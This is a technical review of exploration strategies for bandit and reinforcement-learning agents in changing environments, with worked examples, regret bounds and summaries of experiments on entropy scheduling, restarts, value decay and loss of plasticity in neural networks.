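In Song and colleagues' first example, two arms have success rates of either 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4, chosen with equal probability each round regardless of earlier rounds. Nothing the agent sees in one round helps in the next, so Future Information-Directed Sampling always plays the first arm, which has the higher average, and earns 0.35 a round. Thompson sampling plays each arm half the time and earns 0.325. Information-directed sampling plays the first arm 59% of the time and earns 0.3294.

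In their second example, exploring an inferior arm is very useful. There are six arms and 100 rounds, and the payoffs change once, after round 50. In the first half, one of the first five arms pays 0.9 on average and the other four pay 0.4. Arm 6 pays the number of the arm that will be best in the second half, divided by seven. If arm 4 will be best, arm 6 pays 4/7, or about 0.57. After the change, the best arm pays 3 and the rest pay 0.5.

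Arm 6 is never the best arm in the first half, so Thompson sampling doesn't seek it out. Future Information-Directed Sampling plays it and loses some reward, but finds the best arm almost immediately after the change. A rough calculation shows why this is worthwhile. Four plays of arm 6 lose about 1.6 in reward on average and usually identify which arm will be best after the change. An agent that has to search after the change tries 2.5 wrong arms on average and loses 2.5 on each, a total of about 6.

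Predictive sampling wouldn't play arm 6 either. In every future it draws, one of the first five arms has an estimate of about 0.9, and arm 6 can't yield more than 0.86. Song and colleagues didn't include predictive sampling in their experiments.

Both examples assume that the agent knows exactly how the environment can change. For cases where it doesn't, Song and colleagues train a neural network on records of similar environments to predict rewards and the next few best arms. They tested it on a problem with three arms, played in pairs of rounds. In the first round of each pair, either arm 1 or arm 2 gives a reward of 1, while arm 3 gives a reward whose size reveals which of those two arms will give 1 in the second round. The trained agent learned to play arm 3 first and then the arm it revealed, which averaged about 1.31 per pair, compared with about 0.83 for guessing in both rounds.

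The training records must include every arm's reward in every round and the sequence of best arms. A dispatcher who sees only the road each van took doesn't have such records. The test environments were also artificial, with a useful signal built into an inferior arm. The method's general regret bound is twice as large as Thompson sampling's, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement on problems without such signals.

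### How predictable the best arm is

The six-arm example changes only once and the coin example almost every round, but speed alone doesn't determine how much an agent should explore. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, measure the difficulty of an environment by the entropy of its sequence of best arms. Entropy here means how uncertain the whole sequence is before the run begins. It is zero if the agent could write down the sequence in advance, and high if the best arm keeps changing at random. If H is the entropy of the sequence over T rounds, the average regret per round of Thompson sampling is at most

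σ √(2KH/T).

The proof bounds regret by the information the agent gains. With Thompson sampling, the square of the expected regret in any round is at most 2Kσ² times the information the agent gains in that round about the best arm. Over the whole run, the agent can gain at most H in information about the sequence of best arms, which limits the total regret. If the best arm never changes, H is at most ln K, and the average regret falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

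This measure doesn't count changes that affect all arms equally, such as heavy snow that slows every road by the same amount. Min and Russo simulated two arms whose rewards had shared and separate fluctuations. In one sample run, the shared fluctuations were much faster than the separate ones. Rewards were extremely volatile, but the best arm changed only five times in 1,000 rounds. Across their simulations, regret depended on the speed of the separate fluctuations and hardly on the speed of the shared ones.

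The entropy can also be low when the best arm changes often but predictably. If road A is always best in the morning and road B in the afternoon, the dispatcher can switch twice a day without exploring.

News websites are somewhere in between. In a Yahoo dataset that Min and Russo examined, the site chose from up to 25 articles, each available for 17.9 hours on average. With 25 articles, a new one arrives about every 43 minutes, but most new articles aren't the best available. By Min and Russo's formula, the best article changes only about every 10 hours, so what the site learns about it stays useful for much longer than the 43 minutes between arrivals.

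For any number of arms and any average time between changes of the best arm, there is an environment where no method does much better than the bound, as long as that time is at least as many rounds as there are arms. But the bound can be very loose for a particular problem. If two roads swap places with probability 0.001 per round, it limits the average loss to 0.089 deliveries per van. If the roads' rates differ by 0.2, that limit is only slightly below the 0.1 lost by choosing at random.

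When the best arm changes too quickly and unpredictably to follow, Min and Russo recommend a less ambitious target, such as a sequence of good arms that changes less often. One such sequence stays with its current arm until another arm is better by more than a set amount. In the two-coin game, the other coin is never more than 0.01 better than the known coin. If the set amount is 0.02, a sequence that starts on the known coin never leaves it, so Thompson sampling aimed at this sequence wouldn't explore at all.

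### Organisations in turbulent markets

Management researchers have asked the same question about firms. In *Chasing a Moving Target*, Posen and Levinthal (2012) concluded that change is not in itself a reason for a firm to explore more. They used a bandit model in which the reward probabilities undergo random shocks. The common argument for exploring more in a changing market is that a firm's existing knowledge is losing value, but if the market keeps changing, new knowledge loses value too.

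LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) criticised the analysis because its simulated organisations learned from all their past evidence, including results that shocks had made obsolete, and because it didn't consider the long run. When they let the organisations discard stale evidence and studied long-run performance, some of the original conclusions needed qualification.

The first criticism matters because an agent that averages its whole history has belief inertia, so it may gain little from exploring even if what it learns stays true for a long time. A simulation with such agents can therefore underestimate the value of exploration for an agent that forgets old observations.

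### Live experiments with new videos

Exploration has a clearer advantage when new options keep arriving and each discovery can be used many times, as on a video platform with constant new uploads.

This advantage is difficult to measure. In an ordinary experiment, a platform compares users who receive exploratory recommendations with users who don't, but both groups choose from the same videos. If exploration turns an unknown video into a success, the comparison group gets it too, without having to put up with the less certain recommendations.

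Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users. They divided the users and the videos between two groups, in equal proportions, and recommended to users only videos from their own group. One group's system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, while the other's had no explicit exploration.

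Su and colleagues made a video ineligible for the reserved slots once it had received a set number of positive interactions, so that they would not count views that came directly from those slots. They then counted how many videos passed various levels of success on their own.

| Positive interactions after exploration ended | Period | Videos above this level, compared with no explicit exploration |
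|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration therefore found major successes as well as videos with small audiences. The gap between the groups kept widening in the seven-day counts. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploring group making more videos that attracted an audience.

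These figures count successful videos and don't show whether viewers were more satisfied. Su and colleagues tested the link between the two in a separate four-week experiment, in which both groups had the same recommender but one had a random share of the videos removed. They compared the number of daily users with satisfying interactions, and report that a larger supply of discoverable videos leads to greater long-term engagement. This is indirect evidence that exploration benefits viewers, because removing videos at random also removes established favourites, which exploration didn't discover.

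*Online Matching* (2023) describes another live experiment that explored a collection of about 10 million recently uploaded videos. Its designers divided the collection into ten parts and used 6% of user traffic to explore one of them. Overall user engagement fell by only 0.05%, while more videos gained an audience. Exploring all ten parts at the same intensity would take 60% of traffic, so this result doesn't show how much engagement would fall if the whole collection were explored.

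Exploration can be worthwhile even if only a few new videos are good. Suppose one new video in 1,000 is better than the usual recommendation by 0.2 units of satisfaction per view, and the platform can show it a million times before interest fades. The expected gain from testing a video is 0.001 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200 units. If a test takes 100 views and loses 0.3 units on each, the total loss is 30 units. Even a video that is popular for only a week can justify the testing if the platform can show it enough times in that week.

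The two experiments support exploring on such platforms, but they don't show that a platform should explore more when tastes change faster, because neither varied how quickly new videos arrived or lost their appeal.

### When the speed of change is itself unknown

The case for exploring less depends on knowing how the environment changes. Predictive sampling avoids the second coin because its model specifies that a new coin arrives in 99% of rounds. Methods with worst-case guarantees don't assume such a model, so they have to keep checking neglected arms. When change is fast and unpredictable, these checks use up rounds and bring little benefit.

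Sometimes an agent can learn the speed of change from past data. Min and Russo note that a company with thousands of past website experiments could use them to estimate how quickly the differences between options usually change. Without such data, the agent has to explore to find out.

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the chance of replacing the second coin is 0.99 or 0.001. It can test this by tossing the coin ten times in a row. All ten results agree with probability 0.995 if the coin changes slowly and 0.002 if it changes quickly. The tosses cost about $4.90 in expected reward, and afterward the agent can be almost certain which chance is correct.

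If the coin turns out to be slow, the agent can gain about a third of a cent per round by testing it occasionally, so it earns back the $4.90 in about 1,500 rounds. If the coin is fast, the agent never tosses it again. A result from the fast coin is useless one round later, but knowing that the coin is fast remains useful for as long as the replacement rate stays the same. If that rate can also change, the agent has to repeat the ten tosses from time to time, and whether this is profitable depends on how long the rate stays the same between changes.

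## How do reinforcement-learning agents lose exploration, and how is it restored?

A bandit agent can check a neglected arm in any round, but an agent that moves between states must first reach the state where a neglected action is available. Suppose the dispatcher now steers each van from junction to junction, and a new bridge opens in a district that vans no longer enter. Vans on their usual routes won't find the bridge, and a single exploratory turn may not be enough to reach it.

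### Regions that are hard to reach

*Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) uses two test problems that show how unlikely such a discovery can be. In DeepSea, the agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row and either left or right at each step. It finds a treasure worth 1 only if it moves right every time. Each move to the right subtracts 0.01/N from its reward, so moving left looks better everywhere until the agent has found the treasure. An agent that moves at random finds it with probability 2^(−N) per episode, or about once in 1,000 episodes when N is 10 and once in 10^15 when N is 50.

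In RiverSwim, the agent swims in a river with six positions. Swimming left always succeeds and earns 5 at the left end. Swimming right usually fails because of the current, but earns 10,000 at the right end. An agent that has settled on swimming left, with ε = 0.1, swims right only 5% of the time. By a rough calculation, it reaches the right end about once in two million episodes of 200 steps.

Neither problem changes over time. But if the right end had been poor while the agent was exploring and became rich later, the agent would likewise have almost no chance of finding out with a constant exploration rate. In a bandit problem, an agent exploring at the same rate would discover the change within a few dozen rounds.

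### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

Proofs that a reinforcement-learning agent finds the best policy usually assume that it never stops exploring entirely. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call the standard condition "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". It has two parts:

- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
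- Its policy approaches the greedy one.

The first part is necessary because rewards and transitions are random, so the agent needs unlimited samples to remove the error from each estimate. The second part matters for algorithms such as Sarsa, which updates its estimates using the next action the agent takes. A Sarsa agent that keeps exploring at a fixed rate learns the values of a policy that makes occasional random moves, and these values can rank actions differently from those of a policy without random moves. For example, a path along a cliff edge is a good route only for an agent that never takes a random step.

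An agent can meet the condition by exploring with probability c/n in each state, where n is the number of times it has visited that state. It has to count visits to each state separately. If it instead explored with probability c/t in every state during episode t, the probability of two exploratory actions in a row would be about c²/t². These probabilities have a finite sum over all episodes, so the agent would eventually stop reaching any state that requires two exploratory actions in a row.

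Even with separate counts, very few vans reach the new bridge. Suppose it is two unusual turns away from the usual route, c is 1, and exploring always means taking the unusual turn. Of the first million vans, about 14 take the first turn and about 3 take both. Over the next 99 million, only about 5 more take the first turn, and the expected number that take both is about 0.3.

The condition therefore guarantees success in a fixed environment but gives almost no protection if the environment later changes. The proofs also require a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. A rate of 1/n, for example, gives every past observation equal weight, so even an agent that did reach the bridge would still have belief inertia.

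### How a softmax policy commits

Many agents have no exploration rate. They learn a probability for each action directly and explore only as much as those probabilities allow. The usual form is a softmax policy, which gives action i a score θᵢ and picks it with probability

πᵢ = e^θᵢ / Σ e^θⱼ.

Policy-gradient methods move each score in the direction that raises the expected reward. With a single state, the gradient for action i is

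πᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the action's mean reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The factor πᵢ is the problem. If an action's probability is close to zero, its score hardly moves, however good the action has become.

With two actions, the time to recover has an exact formula, if we treat the updates as continuous. Suppose the neglected action is now better by Δ, and let o be the odds against the agent choosing it. With a step size of η, its probability returns to one half after about

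(o + 2 ln o − 1/o) / (2ηΔ)

updates. The table uses η = 0.1 and Δ = 1.

| Probability of the neglected action when it becomes better | Updates until it reaches one half |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 540 |
| 0.001 | 5,060 |
| 0.0001 | 50,000 |

These figures assume exact gradients, as if the agent knew both mean rewards at every update. The delay therefore can't come from missing or old data, the two faults that slow a bandit agent. It still resembles belief inertia. If the other action used to be better by the same amount, the neglected action's probability needs as many updates to return to one half as it took to fall from there. With a gap of 0.2, as between the dispatcher's roads, all the figures are five times as large.

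The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates, removes the factor πᵢ. With exact gradients, it would bring the action back from a probability of 0.0001 in about 92 updates. But it also lowers probabilities much faster. After 1,000 updates in favour of the other action, the neglected action's probability is about 10^(−44), and an agent that learns only from the actions it takes would almost certainly never try it again.

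Such an agent can also settle on the wrong action in an environment that never changes. Suppose action A always pays 1 and action B always pays 2. The agent starts with equal probabilities and picks A first. Since the reward is positive, the update makes A more likely, and the agent may pick it again. Under the natural gradient, B's probability falls exponentially as the agent keeps picking A, so the chances of picking B have a finite sum and the agent may never try it. The probability that it never does is about 0.2% with a step size of 0.1 and 41% with a step size of 1. Under the ordinary gradient with a step size of 0.1, B's probability falls only to about 5/n after n picks of A. These chances have an infinite sum, as they do under a c/t schedule, so the agent always tries B eventually.

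In *Beyond Variance Reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2021) showed that the outcome can depend on the baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from every reward before updating. Designers usually choose the baseline to reduce noise. In the example, a baseline of 1.5 turns A's reward into −0.5, so picking A makes the agent less likely to pick A again and more likely to pick B. In one of their problems, with three arms, the natural gradient can get permanently stuck on an inferior policy when the baseline minimises noise, but it reaches the best policy with probability 1 under a noisier baseline.

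In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved a limit on algorithms that learn only from their own actions, with no outside information about which action is best. Such an algorithm can reach the best policy with probability 1, but only if its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t. If the shortfall shrinks faster, the algorithm has a positive probability of settling on a worse policy. The limit applies to fixed environments. In a changing one, even the slower kind of algorithm can nearly stop exploring, since after a million picks of A, the ordinary gradient leaves B a probability of about five in a million.

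### What an entropy bonus buys

The usual remedy is to reward the agent for keeping its policy varied. Policy entropy is

H = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ,

which is 0 if one action is certain and ln 2 = 0.69 if two actions are equally likely. The algorithm then maximises expected reward plus τH, where τ is the temperature, or entropy weight. With one state, the best policy for this objective makes each action's probability proportional to e^(rᵢ/τ), so no action's probability ever reaches zero.

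The next table continues the two-action example with a step size of 0.1 and exact gradients. The agent settles on the action whose reward is higher by 1, and then the two rewards swap.

| Temperature | Probability of the worse action before the swap | Reward lost per 1,000 rounds before the swap | Updates until the two actions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 58,000 |
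| 0.2 | 0.007 | 7 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 119 | 37 |

A temperature of 0.1 is almost useless here, and 0.5 wastes an eighth of the agent's choices. The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature. Mistakes can also add up when there are several states. If vans must turn correctly at 100 junctions, with a 0.7% chance of a wrong turn at each, only about half complete the route.

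Another limitation of an entropy bonus is that it keeps each action somewhat random without directing exploration. In a large DeepSea grid, an agent needs 50 particular moves in a row to reach the reward, and random actions are unlikely to produce that sequence.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, can adjust the temperature automatically to keep the entropy near a target. But the target is normally fixed, so it doesn't rise when the environment changes.

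### Setting the entropy weight by the amount of change

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, ask how much entropy an agent should have when the best policy keeps moving. Their method, Adaptive Entropy Scheduling, comes from a bound on dynamic regret in which each round contributes at most

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ.

Here ξ is the distance the best policy has moved since the previous round, λ is the entropy weight, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of following the best policy too slowly, and the second is the cost of acting too randomly. The sum is smallest when

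λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂),

so if the best policy moves four times as far, the entropy weight should double. With both constants equal to 1 and ξ = 0.04, the best weight is 0.2 and the bound is 0.4. A weight four times too small or four times too large gives 0.85.

The agent can't observe ξ, so the method uses an estimate instead and sets λ in proportion to the square root of the estimate's average since the start of the run. This keeps total regret within a constant factor of √(TA), where A is the sum of the estimates. But a single late change barely affects the average. If the best policy stays the same for 9,999 rounds and then moves by 1, the schedule gives a weight of 0.01, whereas the rule for a single round would give 1.

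The proof also assumes that the losses are convex, that every action's probability stays above a minimum, and that the estimate is never smaller than the true movement. It ties the learning rate to λ and requires that the learning rate never fall. Wang and colleagues suggest meeting this last condition by dividing the run into epochs or by never letting λ fall. Within any stretch that the theorem covers, the method therefore can't reduce exploration as the environment settles down, although doing so is one of its main purposes. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues derive a similar bound for small problems with exact planning, and put the errors from sampling and neural networks in a separate term.

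In practice, the estimate comes from temporal-difference errors. Each error is the gap between the value the agent predicted for a state and the reward it received plus the value it predicts for the next state. These errors tend to grow when a change makes old predictions wrong. Adaptive Entropy Scheduling takes the 90th percentile of the error sizes in each batch, smooths it, and uses it to set the entropy weight.

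Wang and colleagues added the method to four algorithms and tested them on 12 simulated tasks, ranging from moving a point between goals to controlling a robot hand. The goals or the physics changed abruptly, steadily, periodically or in a mixture of these ways. After abrupt changes, all four algorithms returned to their earlier performance sooner with the method than without it.

| Algorithm | Time spent recovering, as a share of training | With Adaptive Entropy Scheduling |
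|---|---|---|
| SAC | 14.0% | 7.7% |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 12.1% | 8.4% |
| Soft Q-learning | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| MEow | 11.6% | 6.4% |

They also measured the share of its total reward that each algorithm lost because of the changes. Grouping the tasks into three families gives 48 combinations of algorithm, family and type of change. The loss fell in 45 of these, stayed the same in two and rose in one. The increase, from 25% to 27%, was for PPO on simulated walking robots with abrupt changes.

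On the walking robots, the method increased SAC's reward by 24% even when the environment stayed the same, and by 30% when it changed abruptly. The share of reward SAC lost to abrupt changes fell only from 33% to 30%. For SAC on these tasks, the method seems mostly to have corrected an entropy weight that was wrong even without changes. MEow's loss in the same setting fell from 27% to 3%, which is much stronger evidence that the method helps with change.

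### Resetting exploration after an alarm

Another approach is to let exploration fade and restore it only when the agent's results get worse. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) describes a method called MORPHIN that does this. It uses the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up the differences between each episode's reward and the running average and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. After an alarm, the agent's exploration rate returns to 1 and begins to fall again.

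The agent keeps what it has learned and overwrites only what turns out to be wrong. Its learning rate rises with the size of each temporal-difference error, so an estimate changes quickly after a large error and very little after a small one.

De la Rosa and colleagues tested MORPHIN in a 9 × 9 grid where the goal moved between opposite corners every 300 episodes. Over 1,500 episodes, MORPHIN took 23,292 steps on average, while an ordinary Q-learning agent took 40,684. After each of the first three moves of the goal, MORPHIN settled on a new route within 136 to 175 episodes on average. The ordinary agent took 256 episodes after the first move, and after the next two it didn't settle before the goal moved again. But the ordinary agent's exploration had faded permanently, so the comparison doesn't show whether MORPHIN would beat an agent with a constant exploration rate.

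In a second test, MORPHIN controlled the traffic lights at a simulated junction. It detected a rise in traffic at episode 3,000 and recovered quickly. It did not detect a drop in traffic at episode 8,000 because the new rewards were within the range of earlier ones.

An agent can also restore exploration by raising its value estimates for untested actions, so that it chooses them even without a random element. Q-learning passes these high values back to earlier states, since the value of each state depends on the states it leads to. Each step towards a distant, untested part of the environment then has a high estimated value, so the agent can go all the way there without relying on random moves.

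RestartQ-UCB, an earlier algorithm, uses this idea by discarding what it has learned at fixed times and resetting every estimate to the highest value theoretically possible. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these restarts erase too much and often happen when nothing has changed. They propose two improvements and a third method that combines them.

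A partial restart raises each estimate only by the largest amount the true value could have changed, which the agent calculates from the variation budget. Suppose an episode has five steps, each with a reward of up to 1. If the agent values an action at 1.2 and its true value could have risen by at most 0.5, a partial restart sets the estimate to 1.7 instead of the maximum of 5. The agent then needs far fewer trials to rule the action out again.

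An adaptive restart happens only if the agent expects it to pay off. The agent measures how many episodes it originally needed to learn and uses that number as a unit of time. It then restarts if

C × n < L + B × (n − 1),

where n is the number of units left, C is its reward over the latest unit, L is its reward over the first unit, when it was still learning, and B is its best reward over any unit. If C = 70, L = 40 and B = 100, the agent restarts only if more than two units remain. With less time left, it would not earn back what it lost by learning again.

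Nonaka and colleagues tested both changes together in two small environments, with five runs in each setting. Dynamic regret was 74% lower than with RestartQ-UCB in a randomly generated environment, and 45% lower in a "combination lock" where rewards are hard to find and the rules changed abruptly. Most of the gain came from restarting less often.

The third method, selective restarts, adjusts only the estimates along paths where the agent has noticed a change. It raises them if the result at the end of the path now looks better and lowers them if it looks worse. This method cut regret by 91% in the combination lock, but it used a different learning algorithm, so the reduction can't be attributed to the restarts alone. Partial restarts also require the agent to know the variation budget, which it rarely does in practice. A designer can overestimate the budget to be safe, but a larger budget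 makes a partial restart more like a full one.

### When the other player changes

All these alarms depend on what happens in the places the agent already visits. If the new bridge opens in a district without vans, rewards on the usual route stay the same, and so do the temporal-difference errors. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive restarts can't detect a change that doesn't lower the agent's reward.

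Other agents can cause such changes. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016) give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 4 and the other earns 0. An agent faces an opponent who always defects, so it learns to defect too. Later the opponent switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's previous move. The agent keeps defecting, so the opponent does too, and the agent still earns 1 per round.

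If the agent cooperated once, it would lose 1 in that round, but the opponent would then cooperate, and the agent could earn 3 in every later round. However, an agent that has stopped exploring sees the same moves and rewards before and after the switch. This effect is called shadowing.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call exploration meant to uncover such changes "drift exploration". The simplest version keeps a constant rate of random actions. Their more efficient version, R-max#, builds on R-max, an algorithm that treats each action in each state as giving the maximum reward until the agent has tried it there a set number of times. After τ rounds, R-max# discards its data on each action in each state, so the old data can't outweigh new results, and assumes the maximum again. The agent then plans a route back to the states it has to re-test.

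In one test, the agent was a buyer who valued an item at 10. The seller at first insisted on a price of 8. After 100 rounds of negotiation, the seller would still accept 8 at once but would take 6 if the buyer waited. A buyer who always offers 8 never discovers that the seller would take 6.

| Rounds before R-max# re-tests an action (τ) | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 1.64 |
| 80 | 2.03 |
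| 100 | 2.16 |
| 120 | 1.94 |
| 140 | 1.75 |
| 180 | 1.74 |
| Never (ordinary R-max) | 1.79 |

R-max# did best when the re-testing interval, τ, was close to the time of the switch. When τ was much shorter or much longer, re-testing gave a lower average than never re-testing. As with a sliding window, the right interval depends on how often the environment changes.

Combining R-max#'s re-testing with a change detector worked better than using either alone in another test, where the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma switched strategies with a probability of 0.01 per round. An agent that knew about each switch immediately would have averaged a reward of 2.33. R-max# alone averaged 1.73, and an agent with only a change detector averaged 1.84. Adding constant random exploration to the detector raised the average to 2.05, and adding R-max# instead raised it to 2.09. R-max# makes the agent revisit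 situations where a change would be visible, and the detector lets the agent discard its whole model after detecting a change.

Exploring against another player can change how that player behaves, a risk the dispatcher doesn't face with an empty road. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat loses the opponent's cooperation in the next round, and a less forgiving opponent might never cooperate again. The opponents in these experiments switched between fixed strategies and didn't learn. If several agents learn at once, each one's exploration looks like noise or change to the others.

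### Letting unvisited values fade

R-max# needs a table with an entry for every action in every state, which is impossible in large problems. The method that Störck and colleagues propose, space-sampled value decay, works with neural networks. At each training step, the algorithm picks some states at random from all possible states, whether or not the agent has visited them. It then moves the estimated value Q of each action there a little towards a baseline b:

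Q ← (1 − η)Q + ηb.

When an agent's value estimates decay over time, ordinary learning keeps correcting the estimates for states the agent visits, but old estimates for other states gradually disappear. The idea of letting estimates decay comes from models of how rodents choose between options whose rewards change.

Whether the agent returns to a neglected region depends on the baseline, b. Suppose a van earns 0.6 on the usual route, and the dispatcher's last estimate for the abandoned district is 0.4. With b = 0.8 and η = 0.015, the district's estimated value passes 0.6 after 46 updates, and the dispatcher sends a van there. With b = 0.5, the estimate never reaches 0.6, so the dispatcher forgets the old estimate but doesn't explore. With a high baseline, the dispatcher also sends vans back to roads that are still bad.

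Störck and colleagues tested the method on six tasks that changed during training, with ten runs each. They added it to SAC or to DQN, a standard form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The table compares the average reward per episode with that of PPO, which learns only from recent data and so has no store of outdated experience.

| Task | DQN or SAC | With value decay | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
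| Balancing a pole on a cart | 98.9 | 394.3 | 475.5 |
| Choosing the right box | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Keeping a pendulum upright | 945.0 | 984.1 | 860.1 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | −187.3 | −177.3 | −147.8 |
| Landing on the right pad, continuous controls | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Landing on the right pad, discrete controls | −280.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |

Value decay improved on the original algorithm in every task and had the best average rank of all the methods tested, but its lead in rank was not statistically significant. PPO came first in three of the six tasks. Value decay also helped on most of the tasks when they didn't change, so its gains, like those of Adaptive Entropy Scheduling, are partly unrelated to change.

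The hill task shows how the method can lead an agent to explore again. The car's engine gradually weakens, so the car needs more swings back and forth to reach the top. Each step gives a reward of -1, so every true value is negative and a baseline of 0 is optimistic. The agent therefore comes to slightly overestimate states just outside the car's usual path, and it tries them once that path stops working. Ordinary DQN instead gave large positive values to states near the goal.

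Value decay also reliably found the treasure in DeepSea grids of up to 50 × 50 when its baseline started high and fell during training. The grids did not change, so the result shows that the method can produce long sequences of exploratory moves, but not that it would find a treasure that appeared later.

The algorithm also needs a way to generate possible states. In the box task there are only 2,016 states, and a program can produce any of them. For a robot arm, the designer can draw random joint angles within the permitted range. If the agent sees through a camera, the designer would need another model to produce realistic images, because random pixels don't form a picture of any real place.

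## Is exploring enough if a neural network can no longer learn?

An entropy bonus, a restored exploration rate or an optimistic value estimate can each bring a van back to the new bridge, but the agent benefits only if its neural network learns from the trip. After long training, the network may respond so weakly to new data that its estimate of the bridge's value hardly changes even after many crossings. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It is easy to mistake for a lack of exploration, because in both cases the agent keeps to its old route and its reward stops improving.

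### Comparing an old network with a fresh one

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the loss by a comparison. A network that has already trained on other tasks trains on a new one, and a network with random initial weights does the same. Then

loss of plasticity = final error of the old network − final error of the fresh network.

If both networks train on the same 10,000 bridge trips and end with errors of 0.09 and 0.04, the loss is 0.05. Exploration can't explain the difference, since they had the same data. Forgetting is a separate problem, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

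In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) saved an Atari-playing agent's policy every 10 million frames. They trained another network to predict the rewards each saved policy would collect, one policy after another. The network could learn to predict the rewards for every policy if it restarted from random weights each time, but if it kept its weights, it took longer and longer to reduce its error.

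### The primacy bias

A year earlier, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) had shown in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how badly early training can damage an agent. They controlled a simulated four-legged robot with SAC, an algorithm that trains on samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer. After the first 100 steps, they updated the agent 100,000 times on those steps alone and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered almost a million steps later.

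That training setup is artificial, but an agent with nine updates per step also did poorly. When the researchers gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent, the fresh agent quickly approached the best possible performance. They concluded that the first agent had collected adequate data but failed to learn from it. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the fresh agent also kept collecting its own data.

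To fix this, they reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights at regular intervals but kept the replay buffer. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, and the Atari scores are on a different scale from the robot task scores.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last layer | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
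| SAC, simulated robots | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two algorithms. The rules of these tasks never changed, but the data did because the agent's behaviour changed.

### Continual backpropagation

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested a network on images, so that its actions couldn't affect the data it learned from. The network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder, but accuracy fell from as much as 88% on early tasks to about the level of a simple linear model, or below it, by the 2,000th task.

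In a second test, the network learned five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units at a time:

1. It scores each unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
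2. Among units above a minimum age, it selects a tiny fraction with the lowest scores.
3. It gives these units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that they don't disturb what the network already computes.

At a replacement rate of 0.00001 per update, the algorithm replaces one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates. It eliminated the loss in the test with 100 kinds of object.

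Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its reward collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps. Adding L2 regularisation, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, kept PPO working, with or without continual backpropagation.

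They concluded that lasting plasticity needs a random component that gradient descent doesn't provide. Their results don't fully support this, because L2 regularisation kept the image network improving over at least 5,000 tasks without adding randomness. They also acknowledge that in reinforcement learning, an algorithm's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to gather informative data.

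### Four suspected causes

A unit's dormancy score is its average output size divided by the average for its layer, and the unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If a layer's five units have average output sizes of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4, 0.1 and 0, the layer's average is 1, so the last two units are dormant at a threshold of 0.1. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that networks given more updates per step have more dormant units, and that a trained network with dormant units fits a fixed target worse than a newly initialized network does.

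If a network's weights grow large, they can make the error change so sharply that ordinary training steps overshoot. They can also push units into ranges where their output barely responds to the input. But when Nikishin, Oh and colleagues added L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, to their Atari agent, even the best of six penalty strengths left the overall score about the same.

**Loss of rank.** The effective rank of a network's internal representation is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. If four directions have strengths of 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank at a 99% cutoff is 2. A network using so few directions may represent different situations almost identically and have trouble learning different values for them.

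**Overfitting to early experience** was the original explanation of the primacy bias. According to Klein and colleagues, researchers have since moved towards causes they can measure inside the network, such as the three above.

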